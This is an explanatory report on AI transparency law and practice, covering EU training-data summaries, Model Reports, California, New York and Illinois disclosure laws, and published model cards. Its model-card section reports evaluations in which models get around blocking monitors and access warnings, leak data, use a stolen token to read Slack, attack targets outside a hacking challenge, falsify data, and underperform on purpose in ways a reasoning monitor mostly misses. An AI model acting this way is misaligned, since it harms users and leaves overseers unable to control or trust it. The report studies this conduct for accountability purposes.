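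The number of published summaries rose quickly once the AI Office could impose fines. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The figure of 46 is uncertain because one summary can cover several versions of a model if its content applies equally to all of them. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary.

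The lab grades each summary on up to 242 points. An evaluator marks each point as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and important points count for more. "Transparency" covers whether the summary is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether readers can find and understand the information.

By December the lab had graded 64 summaries and given 15 of them an A or B for transparency. None of those 15 came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. For usefulness, it gave 27 summaries a D+ or lower, including every one it graded from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. In August the lab had noted that no provider named the websites it crawled.

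The best-graded summaries came mostly from smaller or public projects. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend the one for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, as an example to other providers. They also note that SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration, mentions legal and administrative texts and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, which could be useful to a linguist. Phi-4's summary got the worst grade. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

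These grades are a good guide to how fully a company filled in the template, but not to how much it revealed. Bria AI got high marks partly because it uses only licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The grades also count optional details, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law. One researcher scored each of the first five summaries and a second checked the scores, which is less reliable than two independent assessments. The researchers had no access to the training data, so a false but detailed answer could have scored well.

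### The dispute over itemised sources

Many rights holders want providers to disclose far more than the template requires. A European Parliament report, quoted in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. The Commission holds that the AI Act requires only a summary.

Providers have a good practical reason not to list every work. At 1,000 tokens a page, 10 trillion tokens come to 10 billion web pages. A computer can store and search a list that long, but a single page may contain an article, a photograph and readers' comments, all with different owners whom the provider can't reliably identify. This objection doesn't apply to a list of domains. A crawler needs the address of every page it fetches, so the provider can compile the list automatically, and the template lets it publish the list as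 a downloadable file.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025, days before the state's training data law, AB 2013, took effect. Its main argument is trade secrecy. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argues that the law violates its constitutional rights, including free speech. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

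*When Courts Become the Regulator*, by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that the judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard the case on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime.

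Critics of xAI, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, object that much of the data belongs to other people. The objection is fair but incomplete, because a selection of other people's work can be valuable even if every item in it is public. Finding out which sources improve a model, and in what proportions, takes expensive experiments that a rival would like to skip. But the EU template doesn't require the proportions, and AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary. A full list of domains would reveal part of the selection, but the version of Common Crawl would reveal much less, and it is hard to see why a company needs to keep that secret.

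Disclosure can also expose providers to lawsuits, but this fails as an argument against the EU summary, because the AI Act's preamble says one purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. A provider may still reasonably worry that a published list would attract weak claims as well as strong ones, since using a work is not always illegal. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries mentioned data sources that were then the subject of AI training lawsuits. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments.

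A provider could meet many of these concerns by keeping its full list private but telling website owners who ask whether it had trained on content from their sites. The illustrator, whose site is probably too small for the top 10%, would get an answer, and rivals would learn very little. The European Commission recommends this for domains missing from the published list, but providers are free to refuse.

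## Safety reports on the most capable models in the EU and the US

Providers of the most capable models must separately document the damage a model could do if a criminal used it or if it escaped its developer's control. The Model Documentation Form and the summary of training content do not cover these dangers. In the EU, companies that follow the Code of Practice write a long confidential report for the AI Office. California requires a shorter public report, and New York and Illinois will require one from January 2027.

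The EU rules apply to more models than the American laws do. When its synthetic data is counted, the 73-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but it took only about a ninth of the computing power at which the American laws begin to apply.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four extra duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. They must also document serious incidents and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Recital 114 calls for evaluations, particularly before the model first reaches the market, and allows the testers to come from inside or outside the company.

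Section 2 of Annex XI, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds to the technical documentation that the AI Office can request. The provider must describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics and method for finding the model's limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe its adversarial testing, any adaptations such as fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together. This supplies the test results missing from the Form, but a provider could complete the section without explaining why it considers the model safe enough to release.

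The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model and give it to the AI Office without waiting for a request. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it doesn't have to write a Model Report, but it must still meet Article 55 of the AI Act.

### How a company judges that a risk is acceptable

Much of the Model Report depends on another document, the company's Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company assesses risk across all its models. Signatories must always assess four risks:

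- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Discrimination is among the examples, but the report from the supplier of the company with the hiring tool probably won't cover biased scoring. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also score applicants unfairly. The hiring company also has no right to see the report.

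For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable levels of capability, called tiers, at least one of which must be higher than any the model has reached. One tier for biological weapons might be the ability to guide a science graduate through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or users find a way around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

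Each company chooses its own tiers and margin, so two companies with equally dangerous models could follow their frameworks correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. The AI Office receives both the frameworks and the Model Reports, so it can at least see when one company's tiers are more lenient than another's.

### What goes into the Model Report

Under Measure 7.1, the company starts the report by describing the model's architecture, its training, and how it differs from the company's other models. The report covers what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what its tools and surroundings allow it to do. The company also explains how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. It also lists the versions on the market.

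The same measure requires the company to specify how it intends the model to behave. The specification includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse to help with, and the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message). The AI Office can test the model against this specification. If a company lists nerve agents as a topic for refusal and the released model explains how to make one, the fault is clearly in the model or its safeguards.

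The most important part is probably the company's reasons for going ahead, which Measure 7.2 covers. The company must justify in detail why it accepts the risks, including its safety margins, and describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

Suppose a company argues that its model cannot carry out a long cyberattack because it loses track of its plan after a few hours, and that the company's monitoring would catch anyone who tried. Better tools might let the model work for longer, and a thief who copied the weights could run them without any monitoring. The company would have to name both possibilities in advance. If either happened, the company could hardly claim that it was irrelevant to its decision, and would normally have to update the report.

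Under Measure 7.3, the company must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must explain what the tests involved, how it ran and scored them, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans. It must also explain its elicitation, meaning the work it did to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by improving the prompts. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task or that the testers didn't try very hard. The report therefore compares the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk when safeguards are in place.

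Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, either in words, such as "probability: unlikely, impact: high", or in numbers, such as a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. An estimate of "unlikely" is very hard to disprove, whereas later events can show that a numerical estimate was badly wrong.

The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use them to see, for instance, whether a model failed a task because it lacked the knowledge or because the test software crashed. Five samples will reveal only common problems. If a fraction p of all test runs has a flaw, the chance that at least one of n random samples contains it is

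1 − (1 − p)^n

Five random samples have a 97% chance of showing a flaw that occurs in half of the runs, a 41% chance if it occurs in a tenth of them and a 5% chance if it occurs in one run in a hundred. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the rarest of these flaws. It can ask for a "sufficiently large number", and it would make sense to do so for any test on which the company's justification depends. But the company draws the samples itself, so the Office has to trust that they are random. The company must also supply any transcript that affects the understanding of a risk.

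The report then describes the safeguards and their limitations. One limitation the chapter gives is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The company states which attackers its security is meant to keep out. These must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

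Under Measure 7.3, the company also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and which new safeguards it intends to add. None of the American state laws requires this in a transparency report.

Under Measure 7.4, the company attaches any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The company does not have to endorse their findings, and the evaluators and reviewers still decide whether to publish them. A company that used no independent evaluator must show that it met the Code's conditions for doing without one.

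Measure 7.5 concerns discoveries that could affect AI risks more widely. A company might have found a new way to improve models or to spread training over many sites. Its model's written reasoning may have become harder for people to follow, which would make monitoring less effective. The AI Office needs to know about such changes because rival companies may soon make them too, and it could not predict this from the rivals' existing reports.

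Small and medium-sized companies can provide less detail to the extent their size requires. Any signatory can cover several models in a single report if its risk assessment for one cannot be understood without reference to the others.

### The records behind the report and the public summary

The Model Report describes the model's architecture only at a high level. Under Measure 10.1, signatories also keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, the evaluations, the safeguards and, as far as they know, how others have built the model into AI systems. They must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after the model reaches the market and give them to the AI Office on request. The descriptions largely overlap with the information listed in Section 2 of Annex XI.

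Signatories must also keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk management. They don't have to collect this information in one place and can compile it when the AI Office requests it. That saves work, but an account a company writes after a regulator asks for it is less trustworthy than minutes from the meeting where the company approved the release, so the Office would do better to ask for the original documents.

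The public has a much weaker right to this information. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary includes high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would make the safeguards less effective. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as one already assessed.

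Measure 10.2 doesn't name anyone to decide what publication is necessary, so in practice the company makes the first decision. A company could argue that publication is almost never necessary, because the AI Office already has the full report. But outside researchers find mistakes that companies and regulators miss, which is an equally good argument that publication is nearly always necessary. The chapter's preamble supports this second reading, because it recognises the importance of involving academics and civil society and calls for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

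### California's transparency report

California's SB 53 makes publication compulsory but asks for far less. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish seven items about a new model by the time it releases it:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
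- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A developer could fit all of this on one page. None of it concerns test results or risks, and a company choosing a model for its hiring tool would find most of it in ordinary product documentation.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must add four summaries. These cover their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took to follow their published safety framework. The law doesn't prescribe a length for the summaries or a testing method. If no outside evaluator took part, a single sentence saying so would be enough for that summary.

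The revenue test can exclude a well-funded young company with a very capable model. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. If each chip-hour costs $2, the final training run costs about $140 million, which investors could provide long before the company earned $500 million a year. Such a company would have to provide the seven basic items but not a summary of risk.

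SB 53 also covers fewer kinds of danger than the EU Code. Besides the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, its definition of catastrophic risk requires the model to do one of three things: provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition does not include manipulation of public opinion. It also does not clearly cover a model that helps human hackers who remain in charge of the attack, although the EU Code explicitly includes making such attacks easier. Information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form does not count, so a developer can exclude dangerous answers that a user could have found in a textbook.

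SB 53 allows developers to put the required information in a system card or model card, which avoids duplication and suits companies that already publish long system cards. This can be inconvenient for readers, because the law doesn't require developers to mark which passages fulfil which duty. Someone checking compliance might have to search hundreds of pages to find out how much outside evaluation there was.

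Developers can redact the report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. For example, a developer might state that it removed two paragraphs on laboratory methods to protect public safety. Developers must also keep the full text for five years.

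SB 53's requirement that developers explain their redactions offers limited protection, because the law asks only for summaries. A developer can write a vague summary that never mentions a subject, and it then has no redaction to explain. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a seriously misleading omission, but it makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

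The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models used internally, SB 53 requires large developers to send confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. California goes further than the EU on this point, because the EU's duty to write a Model Report depends on placing a model on the market. A model used only inside the company would not normally have its own report.

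### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law. It replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

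The New York State Senate's text of the amendment now has the same seven items, four summaries and grounds for redaction as SB 53, so a company can use one transparency report in both states. Most of the differences are in the other documents. In New York, a large developer needs the state office's agreement to send its summaries of internal-use risks less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to notify the state. New York also requires the safety framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's version.

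Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with New York and renew it at least every two years. It contains the company's names, addresses and contacts, and a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The statement identifies who is responsible for a model but doesn't cover the model's safety. The company with the hiring tool doesn't have to produce any of these documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the law doesn't treat companies that only build on someone else's model as frontier developers.

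Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first state law to require independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, repeats California's list for the transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). It adds that large developers must supply their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but doesn't specify the format. A statement such as "we consider the risk low" is no easier to verify in a machine-readable format, so the benefit will depend on whether developers publish structured results.

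Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the law's transparency section. Since that section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, the auditor should in principle check whether the transparency report is true, but does not have to judge whether the model is safe. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents, and the audit report must cover any material deviations, the company's internal controls, and the audit's methods.

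The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report. Under the engrossed bill, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor would know more than the officials who are supposed to act on the findings.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits and the requirement to have a safety framework both start in January 2028. Large developers will already need a framework in California and New York by then, so Illinois's later date should make little difference to the risk summaries they publish.

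### Where federal pre-emption stands

Congress could displace all three state laws with a federal law on the same subject, which is called federal pre-emption. By late November 2026, the main attempts to pre-empt state AI laws had come from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes.

In December 2025, an executive order required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado replaced that act with a weaker one before any court ruled on the lawsuits against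 it from xAI and the Justice Department.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws. EPIC seems to be right about the executive order, at least in that the order leaves SB 53 in force. The administration can sue a state, but it must then persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. The threat of losing money or facing a lawsuit might still influence states, for example by leading a legislature to narrow its law voluntarily.

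A statute would settle much more. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*).

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would require all frontier developers to file a federal transparency report covering a model's capabilities, uses, restrictions and risk assessments. SB 53 doesn't require smaller developers to report on capabilities or risk. The bill also defines large developers partly by their AI spending, with a threshold of $1 billion over three years and revenue above only $50 million. A well-funded young company would therefore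 be much more likely to qualify than under the states' revenue test. Large developers would also need annual audits.

In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. It is unclear whether the word "new" leaves existing state laws in place. Policy Gradients, a policy publication, describes the bill as overriding new state laws, but the summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets of the clause. If the clause does override those laws, a company could stop publishing the state reports once the federal law took effect.

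On 19 November, Trahan proposed instead that the federal law set a minimum and leave more protective state laws in place. This would probably preserve the Illinois requirement for machine-readable summaries, which doesn't appear in the summary of the federal bill. It would also create disputes over which laws are more protective, such as whether a state report with more headings is better than a federal one with stricter minimum requirements for the underlying safety framework. The Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version there. For now, no federal statute overrides the state reporting requirements, and companies have to plan for all of them.

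### The EU and US documents compared

The table combines the three states where their rules are nearly the same. Illinois entries follow the engrossed bill.

| Document | Reader | Depth | Timing | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | AI Office | All relevant test results, methods, samples, reasons for release, plans for six months | By market release, or slightly later with an interim report | Only what national security law requires; small companies can give less detail |
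| EU records under Measure 10.1 | AI Office, on request | Detailed descriptions of architecture, tests and safeguards | Kept for at least ten years after market release | No right to redact in the measure |
| EU public summary | Public | High-level results and safeguards | When "necessary" | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
| State transparency report, all frontier developers | Public | Seven basic items | By release | Trade secrets; information affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
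| State transparency report, large developers | Public | Basic items and four summaries | By release | As above |
| State summary of internal-use risk | State officials | Summary of any assessment | Every three months or on another schedule | No specific right to redact |
| Illinois audit report | Public and state officials | Compliance, deviations, internal controls | Yearly from 2028 | Same grounds as the transparency report |

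The AI Office does not always receive a complete Model Report, because signatories can redact it where national security laws that apply to them require it. Many of the leading developers are American, and one that tested its model on classified nuclear information might be unable to share the details with a European regulator. The report could then give the least detail on one of the most serious risks. The Model Report is also part of a voluntary code, whereas the state laws bind every developer they cover.

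The EU report is better than the California report for finding mistakes in a company's tests. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help to create a dangerous virus, but gives the model no tools and stops each attempt after a few minutes. The model scores badly, and the company declares the risk low. The AI Office would see the time limit in the description of the test, and the random samples might show the model being cut off halfway through a promising plan. A reader of the California report might learn only that the company assessed the risk and found it below its threshold.

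Public reports make it easier for outsiders to check claims about how a released model behaves. If a company announces that its model refuses to write malicious code, thousands of researchers and customers can try it and publish what they find. They can't do this for a claim that appears only in a confidential report, so the AI Office would have to test it, and the Office has limited staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 providers to fall under these rules. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and recommended expanding the Office's safety unit to 100 people.

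A rough calculation shows why they were concerned. If ten companies each submit three reports a year, and two specialists need a month to examine each report, the work requires five full-time staff. With 300 reports a year it requires 50, not counting the staff needed to test models or investigate incidents.

Secrecy probably also makes companies more candid. A company can tell the AI Office exactly how an attacker might get past its safeguards, which would be irresponsible to publish. It can also admit that its staff disagreed about a release without worrying about press coverage. But customers, insurers and journalists can't put pressure on a company over a weak justification they haven't seen.

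DLA Piper (2026) points out that state transparency requirements can have national effects because anyone can read the published reports. Europeans can read them too, and California's requirements may give them their only guaranteed public account of a model's catastrophic risks. That guarantee covers large developers and models above 10^26 operations. The maker of the 73-billion-parameter model would publish a summary only if it thought one was necessary or chose to do so anyway.

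The AI Office can compare a company's confidential Model Report with its public report. It might find that the company expressed serious doubts about its safeguards only in the confidential one. In California, that could be evidence of a misleading statement, which the state's attorney general has the power to act on. But EU law treats the Model Report as confidential, and neither the Code nor SB 53 provides a way for the AI Office to share it with the attorney general.

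## What published model cards and system cards contain and leave out

Model cards and system cards are the fullest public accounts of a model. No law requires them by name, so companies largely decide what to put in them. Some have become very long. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But the leading companies report far more about how they tested a model than how they built it.

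### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published its system card the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in a section of only a few sentences. OpenAI trained the model on "diverse datasets", filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before it answers. The section doesn't give the parameter count, describe the architecture or state how much compute was used for training. OpenAI's EU summary for the same model is also thin, but it gives more detail about the data, naming Common Crawl and three of the models that generated synthetic text.

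OpenAI describes its tests much more fully. In one, a second model blocks a command and tells Astra not to try anything similar. Astra can then stop, look for a safer way to do the job, or try to get around the block. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on it. In a similar test, the obstacle was a warning from the software environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way past the warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

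A business customer would probably learn more from the tests in simulated offices, where the model handles email, sales software and project management. Astra did something unintended and harmful in 3.4% of these tasks, against 18.8% for Sol. When OpenAI added its standard instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the figures fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. The instructions reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its data leaks stayed at about 4.5%, a finding that a company connecting the model to its customer records could act on.

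OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra or Sol writing the last step of each. Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, when a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI checked how realistic the replays were by having another model try to pick out the original from each pair. That model chose Astra's replay instead 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

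Several outside groups tested the model, and OpenAI includes their reservations along with their results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra very hard simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra targeted open-source projects outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with the model and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in about half of all samples. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

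The most serious admission in the card is that if Astra chose to do badly on a test and hide it, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI told Sol and Astra to make deliberate mistakes in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Any score in the card that suggests Astra can't do something could therefore reflect deliberate underperformance.

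### How Anthropic, Google and open-weight developers differ

Anthropic discloses just as little about how it builds its models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models is useful mostly for its findings about risk and behaviour.

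Some of those findings depend on earlier cards. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the model showed no new worrying tendencies and is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model causes harm by pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). This reasoning is sensible and saves repetition, but it depends on the earlier judgement being right. In its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated this risk "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Someone who reads only the Opus 5 card would not know that the company later became less confident.

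Google publishes a short model card under fixed headings and, for its strongest models, a separate and much longer safety report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on safeguards, monitoring and dangerous capabilities. The part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers how an attacker might use the model, Google's own assessment, independent tests, and the possibility that the model recognised a test or underperformed on purpose.

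Google's short cards have headings very close to those of the EU's Model Documentation Form, including "model dependencies", but the entries can be nearly empty. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the entries on architecture, training data and data processing all refer the reader to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had put more into that earlier card than into its predecessors, as it stated in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). A cross-reference is enough for anything that stayed the same, but these entries don't tell a customer deciding whether to switch from 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro what changed. By August 2026 the chain was longer, with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describing that model as based on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

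Developers of open-weight models can't hide a model's size. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* gives the size, 31 billion parameters, in its title. The page also gives the licence (Apache 2.0, which allows nearly any use) and code that lets a developer run the model within minutes.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, had a card with much more technical detail. Moonshot gave the total number of parameters (1 trillion), the number that each token passes through (32 billion) and the amount of training text (15.5 trillion tokens). With the formula from earlier, a reader could estimate the training compute in a minute:

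6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot's card broadly tells a reader how the company built Kimi K2, but not what harm the model might do. The rest of the card contains benchmark scores and instructions for use, with no section on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's documentation for Astra broadly covers the harm the model might do, but a reader cannot learn from its section on training how OpenAI built the model.

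### What a good evaluation report needs

A test score means little without an account of the test. Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM in 2025, starting with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They ask developers to explain six things:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and what score would be worrying
- how the test was made and graded
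- which version of the model took it, and what the testers did to bring out its full ability
- how the model scored, with the statistical uncertainty
- how people or other systems score on the same test
- how the results led to the company's conclusion about risk

STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a company could satisfy it with a badly chosen test, but its report would at least give readers enough information to notice the flaw.

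In the Astra card, OpenAI uses four biology tests to decide whether a model reaches its "High" level, at which the model could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI sets a threshold for each test based on how well human experts did.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
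| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column shows the scores with refusals counted as correct, because safety training makes the model decline some questions that it could have answered. Astra passes two of the four thresholds on the plain scores and three when refusals count as correct. OpenAI used the second, more cautious count when it decided to treat the model as High.

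By STREAM's standard, this is good reporting in most respects. OpenAI explains why each test is relevant, who wrote the questions, how it graded the answers and how it used the results in its decision. The reporting is weaker on how hard OpenAI tried to bring out the model's abilities. OpenAI mentions "a variety of elicitation methods" for its capability tests in general but doesn't specify which it used for these four.

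The human baselines are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. The 36.4% threshold is the 80th percentile of 12 scientists' scores, so it depends on the performance of two or three people. On a test of 60 questions, a score of 63% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points from the choice of questions alone.

Small differences in method also produce different scores on the same test. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, tested an early version of Astra on what appears to be the same set, left refused questions out of the calculation, and got 57.8%. The card therefore contains three virology scores for the model (55.8%, 57.8% and 63.1%), and a journalist comparing Astra with another company's model could pick the wrong one without noticing.

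OpenAI is unusually open about tests that went wrong. It retired a protein test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from the words "single_true" in the name of a software setting that each question had exactly one right answer. Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled in the same program. OpenAI warns that the score may therefore be too high, and built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends.

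### The fall in the Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to measure what companies disclose, since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, also helped lead the drafting of the EU Code's transparency chapter. The December 2025 edition is the latest on the index's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

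The index has 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of an answer that would earn the point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what goes into a model, including 12 on how the company acquired its data and 9 on computing power and energy. The rest cover the model itself and what happens after release, including its effects on society.

The standard is fairly demanding. To earn the point for one indicator, a company must disclose the five largest sources of data from its own users that went into the model. Google gave a general description of its pre-training dataset and got no point, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

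| Group in 2025 | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and earned six points that no other company earned. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues found that companies were least open about training data, training compute, how people use the models and the models' economic effects. Companies publish many test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

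The fall from 58 to 40 needs some care, because three things changed between the two years.

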